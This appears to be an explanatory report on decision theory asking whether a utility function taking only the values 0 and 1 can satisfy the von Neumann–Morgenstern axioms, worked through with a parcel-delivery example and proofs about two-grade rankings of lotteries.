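# Can a utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1 satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms?

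## What do the VNM axioms say, and what is the argument against a 0–1 utility?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If an agent's ranking of risky options meets a few conditions, called the VNM axioms, the agent behaves as if it had assigned a number, a utility, to every possible result and ranked each option by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the results. Conversely, any agent that ranks options by expected utility meets the conditions.

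Some goals seem to be either met or not met. A natural way to describe an agent with such a goal is a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome that meets the goal and 0 to every outcome that does not. One argument is that no such function can satisfy the VNM axioms, because they require more grades of value than two numbers can supply. The question is relevant to AI alignment, where people describe an artificial agent by its "terminal utility function", a utility function over what the agent values for its own sake.

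### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

Suppose a woman is waiting for a parcel that will arrive on Thursday, Friday or Saturday, or not at all, and her goal is to have it by Friday. These four possibilities are the outcomes. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in every respect the agent cares about. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term the same way. So "Thursday" is a full outcome only if she cares about nothing except when the parcel comes. If she also cares about the postage, "Thursday for £5" and "Thursday for £12" are different outcomes.

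She can choose a delivery service but not the outcome itself, and each service gives her some chance of each outcome. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. A guaranteed Friday delivery is also a lottery, with probability 1 on Friday and 0 on everything else. The four outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, including the four that make one outcome certain.

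A mixture is a lottery between lotteries. For lotteries L and M and a probability a, the mixture aL + (1−a)M gives L with probability a and M otherwise. If the shop tosses a fair coin to decide between its express and its ordinary service, the recipient faces the half-and-half mixture of the two:

| | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
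| Coin toss between them | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row assumes that only the final probabilities of the coin toss matter. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, Reduction. *Decision Making under Risk*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare's graduate microeconomics lecture notes, includes it in the definition of a lottery. The notes limit the theorem to cases where the probabilities are given, as in a casino; if the agent has to form her own degrees of belief, a further theory is needed.

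### The axioms

L ≽ M means that the agent considers L at least as good as M. The agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written L ~ M, when both hold.

**Completeness.** For any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent may be indifferent but never lacks a view.

**Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

Someone who violates transitivity can be exploited by what philosophers call a money pump. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, he pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, so he ends up with C again, three pence poorer. The book notes that this version fails against anyone who knows which offers are coming, because he would foresee the last swap and stop at B. But a different sequence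 of offers leaves even a person with full foresight with A minus a penny when he could have kept A. According to the book, almost every violation of the VNM axioms can similarly lead someone to choose a plan that is worse than another available plan. This is one reason to treat the axioms as requirements of rationality and not just as convenient assumptions.

**Independence.** Mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion preserves their order. In the strict form, if L ≻ M (L is better than M), then aL + (1−a)N ≻ aM + (1−a)N for any lottery N and any a with 0 < a ≤ 1. In the weak form, if L ≽ M (L is at least as good as M), then aL + (1−a)N ≽ aM + (1−a)N.

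Suppose the recipient prefers certain delivery on Friday to certain delivery on Saturday, then learns that the depot has a one-in-ten chance of losing the parcel whichever she picks. Under the strict form, she still prefers the Friday service. The weak form alone would let her become indifferent, but not prefer Saturday. MIT OpenCourseWare uses a single "if and only if" condition, in which the mixture containing L ≽ the mixture containing M exactly when L ≽ M. Given completeness, this condition implies both the strict and weak forms. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, instead uses one clause for strict preference and another for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the "if and only if" condition.

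Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, the prizes are as follows:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. But the options in each pair differ only when the ball is not red, in which case one gives £1000 for sure and the other gives a 95% chance of £1200. Each pair therefore mixes the same two lotteries with a fixed prize for red, so independence requires the same choice in both. One defence of the common preferences is that the table leaves out part of the outcome, such as the frustration of drawing blue after turning down a sure £1000. Including that frustration may remove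 the conflict with the axiom.

**Continuity.** Preferences do not jump as probabilities change smoothly. There are three common wordings.

- Archimedean: if L ≻ M ≻ N, some mixture of L and N, with both weights above 0, is strictly better than M, and another is strictly worse than M.
- Solvability: if L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Closed: for any L, M and N, the weights a at which aL + (1−a)M is at least as good as N form a closed set, and so do the weights at which it is at most as good. A closed set contains its own limits, so if the mixture is at least as good as N at weights arbitrarily near 0.7, it is at least as good at 0.7 as well.

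A recipient who won't accept any risk of losing the parcel violates all three. She prefers Thursday to Saturday and Saturday to never, but she prefers a sure Saturday to any gamble with a chance of never. No mixture of Thursday and never is better than Saturday or exactly as good, however close the chance of Thursday is to 1. The set of weights on Thursday at which the mixture is at most as good as Saturday contains every number from 0 up to 1 but not 1 itself, so it is not closed.

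*Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) uses the solvability version of the continuity axiom, while MIT OpenCourseWare uses the closed version and mentions the Archimedean one as an alternative. All three yield the same theorem when combined with completeness, transitivity and the full independence axiom. Without those axioms, the three may not be equivalent, so a claim that a ranking "violates continuity" is incomplete unless it specifies the version.

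### The theorem

Take a finite, non-empty set of outcomes. An agent's ranking of the lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x and the sums run over all outcomes. A function u of this kind is a VNM utility.

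One direction is short. Write U(L) for the expected utility of L. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities:

U(aL + (1−a)N) = aU(L) + (1−a)U(N).

Independence holds because, when aL + (1−a)N is compared with aM + (1−a)N, the term (1−a)U(N) cancels and the positive factor a divides out, leaving a comparison of U(L) with U(M). Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for real numbers. Solvability holds because, if U(L) ≥ U(M) ≥ U(N) and U(L) ≠ U(N), a mixture of L and N that puts weight (U(M) − U(N)) / (U(L) − U(N)) on L is exactly as good as M.

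Conversely, we can construct u from the axioms. With finitely many outcomes, there is a best one and a worst one. If the agent is indifferent between these two, she is indifferent between everything, and u can be 0 throughout. Otherwise, let u(x) be the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that she always strictly prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.

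Suppose the recipient cares about the delivery day by degrees. Thursday is best and never is worst, so they get utilities 1 and 0. She is indifferent between a sure Friday and a 90% chance of Thursday with a 10% chance of never, so Friday gets 0.9. A sure Saturday is as good to her as a 30% chance of Thursday with a 70% chance of never, so Saturday gets 0.3. We can value a delivery service by replacing each outcome with the gamble that is exactly as good. The independence axiom permits this because it holds for indifference as well as preference. Each service then becomes a single gamble between Thursday and never. The chance of Thursday is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55 for the ordinary service and 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.9 for express. These chances are the services' expected utilities, and she prefers express because it gives her the higher chance of Thursday.

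The construction also shows that choosing a number for the best outcome and a lower one for the worst fixes all the other utilities. If x is exactly as good as a chance a of the best outcome and 1−a of the worst, every function v that represents the same preferences must have v(x) = a·v(best) + (1−a)·v(worst). So two functions u and v represent the same preferences if and only if v = αu + β for some α above 0 and some β. The recipient's utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 could equally be 10, 9, 3 and 0, or 25, 23, 11 and 5.

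VNM utilities carry more information than a ranking of outcomes does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the outcomes "dry and unencumbered", "dry with an umbrella" and "wet" have utilities 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so she takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she leaves it. The gaps between the utilities reflect how much risk an agent will accept to get one outcome instead of another.

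Because a utility function can be rescaled without changing the preferences it represents, the values 0 and 1 are not special. If a utility function takes exactly two values, a high one h and a low one l, subtracting l and dividing by h − l turns them into 1 and 0. An argument against a 0–1 utility therefore has to be an argument against any utility function with exactly two values.

Independence can also be pictured geometrically. If the only outcomes are Thursday, Saturday and never, each lottery is a point in a triangle, with its chance of Saturday on the horizontal axis and its chance of Thursday on the vertical axis. MIT OpenCourseWare proves that the sets of equally good lotteries are parallel straight lines across this triangle, unless the agent is indifferent between everything. For the recipient above, they are the lines on which the chance of Thursday plus 0.3 times the chance of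 Saturday is constant.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. The 2026 text appears to be a later build of the same work. It covers both directions of the theorem for finitely many outcomes and states independence as an "if and only if". It also proves that multiplying u by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged.

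Li's proof, in the proof assistant Lean 4, adds the full uniqueness clause, but its continuity axiom has a flaw as printed. The usual Archimedean axiom starts from L ≻ M ≻ N. Li's starts from L ≽ M ≽ N with L ≻ N, so it also applies when M is L itself. It then requires a mixture of L and N that is strictly better than L, but Li proves elsewhere in the paper that any such mixture is strictly worse than L. So only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's axioms as written. The Lean code has the same wording. Lean would not catch this flaw, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as entered. The theorem itself still holds, since the Isabelle proof uses solvability and does not have the problem.

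### Utilities of outcomes and utilities of lotteries

The function u takes an outcome and returns a number, and the function U takes a lottery and returns the expected value of u. With four outcomes, u is a list of four numbers, while U assigns a number to every lottery over those outcomes. The two functions agree on sure outcomes, because the expected utility of a guaranteed Saturday is the utility of Saturday.

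That agreement makes u and U easy to confuse, and sources name them differently. MIT OpenCourseWare calls u the "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function". Parsert and Kaliszyk warn that u is properly a "Bernoulli utility function" and that the von Neumann utility is its expected value, U. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to acts. This report follows the MIT usage from here on, so a VNM utility is always a function on outcomes.

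The theorem also treats U and u differently. U must give better lotteries higher numbers, and it must be the expectation of some u. A function can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, when every utility is positive, the square of U ranks the lotteries in the same order as U, but it is not linear in the probabilities, so it is not the expectation of any u.

### The argument against two scores

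The recipient from earlier only wants her parcel by Friday, so delivery on Thursday or Friday gets 1, while delivery on Saturday or no delivery gets 0. A VNM utility that gives every outcome either 0 or 1 is a 0–1 utility, and the outcomes that get 1 form its goal set, here Thursday and Friday.

If the recipient never faced any risk, nobody would object to a 0–1 utility. Choices between sure outcomes need only a complete and transitive ranking, and sorting the four outcomes into "in time" and "too late" provides one. Doubt arises because the VNM axioms also cover lotteries and imply many grades of preference among them. The doubt can be stated in four steps, which are a reconstruction and not any particular author's wording.

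1. The agent scores each state of the world 1 if its goal is met there and 0 if it is not, and it has no other scores.
2. The VNM axioms require that between any two options of unequal value there are further options of intermediate value.
3. Two scores leave no room for anything in between.
4. So the scores cannot represent preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms.

The claim about intermediate value, which looks the most doubtful of these steps, is a theorem. Suppose L is strictly better than M. L is the same lottery as ½L + ½L. By the strict form of independence, replacing one of those halves with M gives a strictly worse lottery, so L ≻ ½L + ½M. Replacing the other half gives M, which is strictly worse again, so ½L + ½M ≻ M. The even mixture therefore lies strictly between L and M. A more general version appears as an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare, and Li proves it for every weight strictly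 between 0 and 1.

This step can be repeated. The mixture with three quarters of L ranks between L and the even mixture, the mixture with seven eighths of L ranks between L and that one, and so on. Any agent who satisfies the axioms and is not indifferent between everything therefore has infinitely many levels of preference. The proof doesn't use the continuity axiom, so giving up that axiom alone doesn't avoid the conclusion.

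Step 3 holds because a function that represents the ranking L ≻ M ≻ N must assign L a higher number than M, and M a higher number than N. This requires three different numbers, but a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 has two.

In the parcel example, let L be guaranteed delivery on Friday and M guaranteed delivery on Saturday. The recipient prefers Friday. Under the axioms, she must then rank a coin toss between the two below Friday and above Saturday. Friday scores 1 and Saturday scores 0.

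How the argument treats that coin toss depends on what the scores in its last two steps apply to. The opening premise is about states of the world, which suggests that only the four outcomes have scores and that the coin toss is valued by averaging them. But the premise about intermediate value is about options, which include lotteries. If the scores apply to options, the coin toss itself must get either a 1 or a 0.

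## Does scoring outcomes 0 or 1 break any of the axioms?

Scoring outcomes 0 or 1 does not break any of the axioms. Suppose the recipient gives 1 to Thursday and Friday and 0 to Saturday and never. She values a coin toss between Friday and Saturday at ½, the average of 1 and 0. If she ranks every lottery by its probability-weighted average score, her preferences satisfy all the VNM axioms.

### Expected utility as the probability of meeting the goal

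Let G be the goal set, and let u be 1 on G and 0 elsewhere. In the expected utility of a lottery L, each outcome x outside G contributes L(x) × 0 = 0, and each outcome in G contributes L(x) × 1 = L(x). Therefore

U(L) = Σ L(x)u(x) = L(G),

where L(G) is the total probability that L gives to the outcomes in G. This is the goal probability of L. An agent with a 0–1 utility prefers whichever lottery is more likely to meet its goal. For the recipient, the express service has a goal probability of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the ordinary service has 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The coin toss between the two services has 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7, halfway between them.

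In *Utility-Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson call a utility function that jumps from zero to one at a set level an "aspiration utility function". They trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1955 that people could simplify decisions by classing each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They say that an executive who gives a manager a performance target is in effect asking the manager to act on such a function.

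*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) starts from the same rule, which is to choose the action most likely to meet a known target. It then lets the target be uncertain, and the utility of an outcome becomes the probability that it meets the target. The earlier recipient whose utilities for the delivery days were 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 fits this description. She chooses as if she had an unknown deadline, with a 10% chance that it is Thursday, 60% Friday and 30% Saturday. A Friday delivery then meets the deadline with probability 0.9 and a Saturday delivery with probability 0.3. The ordinary service meets it with probability 0.55, the same as its expected utility for her. This calculation assumes that the deadline is independent of when the parcel comes.

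Bordley and LiCalzi prove that maximising the probability of meeting a target satisfies the axioms of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which covers agents who form their own degrees of belief. They credit Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) with a similar result for the VNM axioms. So maximising the probability of success is compatible with maximising expected utility. Utility takes only the values 0 and 1 when the agent knows the target, because each outcome then meets it with probability 0 or 1.

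### Checking the axioms

Take three delivery services: express (L), with a goal probability of 0.9, standard (M), with 0.6, and economy (N), with 0.2.

The preference L ≽ M means that L(G) ≥ M(G). Completeness holds because, for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Transitivity holds because if L(G) ≥ M(G) and M(G) ≥ N(G), then L(G) ≥ N(G).

For independence, mix L and M with N in the same proportion and subtract one goal probability from the other:

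[aL(G) + (1−a)N(G)] − [aM(G) + (1−a)N(G)] = a[L(G) − M(G)].

Mixing multiplies the gap by a. Since a is above 0, the gap keeps its sign, and a gap of zero stays zero. This proves the "if and only if" version of the axiom, which implies the strict and weak forms. Suppose the shop tosses a fair coin and, on tails, sends the parcel by economy whatever the recipient chose. Choosing express now gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and choosing standard gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Express is still better, though the gap has halved from 0.30 to 0.15.

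The same arithmetic applies to the Allais urn. Suppose a player only wants to win at least £1000. If the ball is not red, a sure £1000 meets her goal with probability 1, and the gamble on £1200 meets it with probability 0.95. A fifth of the balls are not red, so the gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01 in both pairs. She therefore prefers A to B (0.20 to 0.19) and C to D (1 to 0.99). If she needs £1200 instead, she prefers B and D, because each gives her a 19% chance and A and C give her none. No goal set produces the popular combination of B over A and C over D.

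For continuity, mix express with economy, putting weight a on express. The goal probability is 0.9a + 0.2(1−a) = 0.2 + 0.7a. This exceeds standard's 0.6 exactly when a exceeds 4/7, or about 0.571. All three wordings of the axiom hold:

- Archimedean: a weight of 0.6 gives 0.62, which is better than standard, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.55, which is worse.
- Solvability: a weight of 4/7 gives exactly 0.6.
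- Closed: the mixture is at least as good as standard at the weights from 4/7 to 1 and at most as good at the weights from 0 to 4/7. Both intervals include their endpoints.

The same holds for other numbers, because the goal probability of a mixture always changes linearly with the weight. So it takes every value between the goal probabilities of the two lotteries being mixed, and the weights at which it is at least, or at most, some fixed value form a closed set.

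The theorem implies this result because it doesn't restrict the values that u may take. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) both state the theorem for real-valued utilities without requiring more than two values. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) separately proves that ranking lotteries by the expectation of any real-valued u satisfies independence.

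In a post on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, Paul W writes that the VNM framework allows a utility function that equals 1 on some measurable set of outcomes, such as "no global catastrophe for humanity in time period X", and 0 on the rest. An agent with this utility would prefer a policy with a 3% risk of catastrophe to one with a 5% risk, because its probability of reaching the goal is 0.97 rather than 0.95. Paul W gives no proof, but the calculations above prove the claim for finitely many outcomes. The "measurable" condition matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes, because some sets may then have no defined probability, and G must have one.

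### Goals that no outcome meets, or that every outcome meets

The goal set may be empty. If the recipient wants her parcel by Wednesday and the earliest possible delivery is Thursday, every outcome gets 0 and every service has a goal probability of 0. The goal set may also contain every outcome. If a recipient is content whether or not the parcel comes, every service has a goal probability of 1.

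If every outcome scores 0, or every outcome scores 1, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries and the axioms hold trivially. Completeness, transitivity and the weak form of independence hold because every comparison is a tie. The strict form of independence and the Archimedean axiom hold because they apply only where there is a strict preference. Solvability holds because any mixture gives the required indifference, and the closed version of continuity holds because the set of weights is always the whole interval from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to the first utility function gives the second, so an agent whose goal is impossible has the same preferences as an agent whose goal cannot fail.

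Some versions of the axioms exclude constant utility functions. Denœux requires the ranking to be "non-trivial", which usually means that the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another. His theorem then needs u to be non-constant, although the printed statement omits that condition. Hosoya has no such requirement and allows a constant utility. The difference doesn't matter when some outcomes meet the goal and others don't, because the agent then strictly prefers a sure success to a sure failure.

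The constant functions 0 and 1 are the only 0–1 utilities that satisfy Li's flawed continuity axiom. But the axiom rules out every non-constant utility function, whatever its values, so it is no evidence against using two scores.

### The jump from 0 to 1

A 0–1 utility satisfies continuity even though it jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between, because the axiom concerns changes in the probabilities rather than changes in the outcome. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain the axiom as saying that an agent's valuation of a lottery changes smoothly as its probabilities vary. With a 0–1 utility, moving one percentage point of probability from "never" to "Thursday" raises the recipient's expected utility by 0.01, whether the goal probability started at 0.2 or 0.99.

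The recipient in the previous section who refused any risk of losing the parcel violated the axiom because her preferences jumped when the chance of Thursday reached 1. A recipient with a 0–1 utility has no such jump in her preferences. She gives a sure Saturday a utility of 0, so she prefers any chance of Thursday.

The construction of u sets each outcome's utility to the chance p of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between best and worst. Continuity guarantees only that some such p exists from 0 to 1, and p can be exactly 0 or 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the construction with four outcomes, each strictly better than the next, so the middle two get numbers strictly between 0 and 1. For the recipient with a Friday deadline, however, Thursday is tied for best and never is tied for worst. Friday is exactly as good as Thursday, so its p is 1, and Saturday is exactly as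 good as never, so its p is 0. The construction therefore gives Thursday, Friday, Saturday and never the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Continuity of u itself means that close outcomes have close utilities. This definition requires some measure of how close two outcomes are, and Hosoya notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs no such measure. Their axioms therefore don't determine whether u is continuous.

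The distinction matters when outcomes form a continuum. Suppose the outcomes are exact arrival times, and the recipient counts any arrival up to and including midnight on Friday as a success. Her utility is 1 at midnight and 0 at any later time. She prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of success to a sure arrival after midnight, however short the delay, but she prefers a sure arrival at midnight to the gamble.

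This violates a stronger condition that Hosoya discusses, which requires preferences to be preserved under limits of this kind as well as under changes in probability. He proves that a ranking satisfies this condition and independence exactly when it has a bounded, continuous VNM utility, and he credits Grandmont (1972) with an earlier version of the result. But the stronger condition is not one of the VNM axioms. The VNM continuity axiom covers only changes in the weights between fixed lotteries, and in the example every arrival is certain and only the time changes.

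Hosoya also considers the condition too strong for standard applications in economics, because it excludes unbounded utilities of money such as √x and log x. He proposes a weaker condition that allows those functions but still requires u to be continuous, so the 0–1 utility with the midnight deadline fails it too. A millionth of a second arguably shouldn't matter to a person waiting for a parcel. This is a reason to doubt that the 0–1 utility describes what she wants, but it doesn't show that her preferences violate the VNM axioms.

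Economists have used utility functions with jumps to model aspiration levels. In *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008) add the overall probabilities of reaching and missing an aspiration level to an ordinary expected-utility model. They find that the resulting model is equivalent to expected utility with a discontinuous utility function.

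### Which step of the argument fails

The four-step argument fails at its third step, which claims that nothing can lie between the two scores. The first step is true here by assumption, since each outcome scores 0 or 1. The second is the theorem that a mixture of two unequal options lies strictly between them, and a 0–1 utility satisfies it. A sure Friday has a goal probability of 1 and a sure Saturday has 0. A mixture of the two has a goal probability equal to its chance of Friday, so an even mixture has 0.5 and one with a three-quarters chance of Friday has 0.75. That chance can be any number from 0 to 1, so the recipient has infinitely many levels of preference.

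U, which represents her ranking of lotteries, takes every value from 0 to 1, so it supplies the numbers that seemed to be missing in the third step. Only u, which applies to outcomes, is limited to two values. She therefore ranks the sure outcomes in just two classes, but the axioms don't require a third. If she had to assign 0 or 1 to the coin toss itself, the third step would hold and the argument would succeed.

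## Why can lotteries not be scored only 0 or 1?

Suppose the recipient has to score every lottery 0 or 1, whether it is a delivery service for sure or a coin toss between services, and uses each score at least once. She strictly prefers any lottery scored 1 to any lottery scored 0, and is indifferent between lotteries with the same score. In this two-grade ranking, lotteries scored 1 form the upper grade and lotteries scored 0 form the lower grade.

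A ranking that scores every lottery either 0 or 1 is complete and transitive, because it orders lotteries by a number. But it violates both the strict form of independence and the closed version of continuity. Each violation can be proved without assuming the other axiom.

### Proof from strict independence

If L is a lottery from the upper grade and M is one from the lower grade, the agent strictly prefers L to M. By strict independence, she must then rank their even mixture strictly between them, so L ≻ ½L + ½M ≻ M. But the mixture is also a lottery, so it must belong to one of the two grades. Since she is indifferent between lotteries in the same grade, she would be indifferent between the mixture and either L or M, which contradicts that ranking.

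For the recipient, the mixture could be a coin toss between guaranteed Friday and guaranteed Saturday delivery. She is indifferent between the coin toss and guaranteed Friday delivery if she scores the toss 1, and between the coin toss and guaranteed Saturday delivery if she scores it 0.

A five-star scale would fail too, because strict independence implies infinitely many levels of preference, as the first section showed. Fishburn (1988) proves in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that if L ≻ M, a mixture of the two with more weight on L is always strictly better than one with less. For example, let A be the mixture with weight 0.9 on L, and let B be the one with weight 0.6. Strict independence makes A better than M. B gives A with probability ⅔ and M with probability ⅓, because ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6. Replacing M with A in this lottery produces A itself, so strict independence also makes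 A better than B. Every weight therefore needs its own level, so there are at least as many levels as there are real numbers from 0 to 1.

These proofs use the Reduction assumption from the first section, that a coin toss between L and L is the same lottery as L. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms rule out two grades more directly, because they assumed the in-between property for every mixture of two unequal options instead of deriving it from independence.

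### Proof from closed continuity

Again let L be in the upper grade and M in the lower grade, and let the weight a in the mixture aL + (1−a)M range from 0 to 1. A mixture is in the upper grade exactly when it is at least as good as L, and in the lower grade exactly when it is no better than M. By closed continuity, the set of weights that put the mixture in the upper grade is closed, and so is the set that put it in the lower grade. The upper set contains 1 and the lower set contains 0. Every weight belongs to exactly one of these sets.

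The interval cannot be split in this way. Its left end is in the lower set and its right end is in the upper set. If its midpoint is in the upper set, we keep the left half, and if the midpoint is in the lower set, we keep the right half. The half we keep still has its left end in the lower set and its right end in the upper set, so we can repeat the step forever, and the two ends converge to a single number s. Both sets contain points arbitrarily close to s, and both are closed, so s is in both sets, which is impossible because no weight can be in both.

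Suppose the recipient scores a lottery 1 when its goal probability is at least 0.9, and let L be a sure Friday and M a sure Saturday. The midpoints 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 are in the lower set, the next two, 0.9375 and 0.90625, are in the upper set, and the sequence continues with 0.890625 and so on towards 0.9. The lower set is not closed, because the weights 0.89, 0.899, 0.8999 and so on are in it and get arbitrarily close to 0.9, which is in the upper set. If she instead scores the lottery at 0.9 as 0, the upper set is not closed, because 0.91, 0.901, 0.9001 and so on are in it and approach 0.9, which is now in the lower set.

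The proof of the VNM theorem uses the same fact about closed sets to show that, under continuity, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as a given outcome x. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) shows that the weights at which the gamble is at least as good as x form a non-empty closed set, as do the weights at which it is at most as good. Together the two sets cover the whole interval, so they must share a weight, and at that weight the gamble is exactly as good as x.

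*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) shows more generally that if a complete and transitive ranking satisfies closed continuity, there is always an option strictly between any two unequal ones. Either closed continuity or strict independence is therefore enough for the second step of the four-step argument, so an agent with exactly two grades has to give up both.

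### Three rules that use two grades

There are many ways to sort lotteries into two grades. Three simple rules use only the goal probability:

- The possible rule scores a lottery 1 if its goal probability is above 0.
- The certain rule scores it 1 if its goal probability is exactly 1.
- The threshold rule scores it 1 if its goal probability is at least some fixed number, here 0.9.

The express, standard and economy services have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of delivering the parcel in time. All three score 1 under the possible rule and 0 under the certain rule. Under the threshold rule, express scores 1 and the other two score 0. Standard and economy therefore score the same under every rule, so none of the rules gives the recipient a reason to pay anything to upgrade from economy to standard, although the upgrade would triple her chance of getting the parcel in time.

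All three rules rank a sure Friday delivery above a sure Saturday delivery. Suppose the shop tosses a fair coin. On heads it delivers on the day she chose, and on tails it delivers on Saturday. Her probability of meeting her goal is 0.5 if she chooses Friday and 0 if she chooses Saturday. The certain and threshold rules score both options 0, so she is indifferent, which violates strict independence. The possible rule still ranks Friday higher here, but it violates strict independence if tails means Friday delivery instead, because the probabilities are then 1 and 0.5 and both options score 1.

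MIT OpenCourseWare describes independence as a condition of "dynamic consistency", meaning that the agent does not change her mind after the coin toss. A recipient who follows the certain rule can fail this condition. Before the toss, she regards Friday and Saturday as tied, so she is willing to commit to Saturday. If the coin lands heads, she wishes she had chosen Friday.

The possible and certain rules do satisfy the weak form of independence. Under the possible rule, a mixture can succeed if either of its parts can, so its score is the higher of the two parts' scores. Replacing one part with a lottery that scores at least as high cannot reduce that maximum. Under the certain rule, a mixture is sure to succeed only if both parts are, so its score is the lower of the two parts' scores. The same replacement cannot reduce that minimum.

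The threshold rule violates even the weak form. Two services with goal probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 both score 1, so the recipient is indifferent between them. Mixing each in equal parts with a third service whose goal probability is 0.85 gives probabilities of 0.875, which scores 0, and 0.90, which scores 1. She therefore strictly prefers the second mixture, but the weak form requires her to be indifferent between the two.

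| | Possible (above 0) | Certain (exactly 1) | Threshold (at least 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | meets | meets | meets |
| Strict independence | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak independence | meets | meets | fails |
| "If and only if" independence | fails | fails | fails |
| Archimedean continuity | meets trivially | meets trivially | meets trivially |
| Solvability | meets trivially | meets trivially | meets trivially |
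| Closed continuity | fails | fails | fails |

Choosing a different threshold would not help. A two-grade ranking must be the possible rule or the certain rule if it depends only on the goal probability, puts sure success above sure failure, and satisfies weak independence. Suppose some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 scores 1. It then ties with sure success, and weak independence preserves the tie when each is mixed with sure failure. If the weight on each is p, the goal probabilities become p² and p, so p² also scores 1. Repeating the step with a weight of p² shows that p³ scores 1, and so on. Weak independence also implies that a higher goal probability never scores lower. Since the powers of p approach 0, every positive probability scores 1, which is the possible rule. If no probability strictly between 0 and 1 scores 1, the ranking is the certain rule.

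Any two-grade ranking satisfies both the Archimedean axiom and solvability. The Archimedean axiom applies only when L ≻ M ≻ N, which requires three grades. Solvability holds because if L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ties with L or N, and putting all the weight on that lottery gives a mixture exactly as good as M. The recipient in the first section who refused any risk of losing the parcel violated both axioms, but only because she also distinguished Thursday from Saturday. A recipient who follows the certain rule is equally intolerant of risk but violates neither axiom.

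Uyanik and Khan use a stronger Archimedean axiom that does apply to two grades. If L ≻ M, then for any third lottery N, some mixture with positive weight on both L and N must still be better than M, and some mixture with positive weight on both M and N must still be worse than L. All three rules fail this axiom. Under the possible rule, a sure Saturday mixed with any chance of Friday, however small, is as good as a sure Friday. Under the certain rule, a sure Friday mixed with any chance of Saturday is no better than a sure Saturday. Under the threshold rule, the express service is exactly at 0.9, so mixing it with any chance of a sure Saturday drops it to the lower grade.

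### Could such preferences still be rational?

The proofs show that a two-grade ranking violates the axioms, but someone could reply that the axioms are too strict. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* defends some preferences that violate both independence and continuity. One of his examples compares two lottery tickets with the same chance of winning a week in Hawaii. The first gives nothing if it loses, and the second gives a copy of a favourite magazine. Under strict independence, anyone who prefers the magazine to nothing must prefer the second ticket. Lehmann thinks that a buyer thinking about the holiday could reasonably be indifferent between the tickets.

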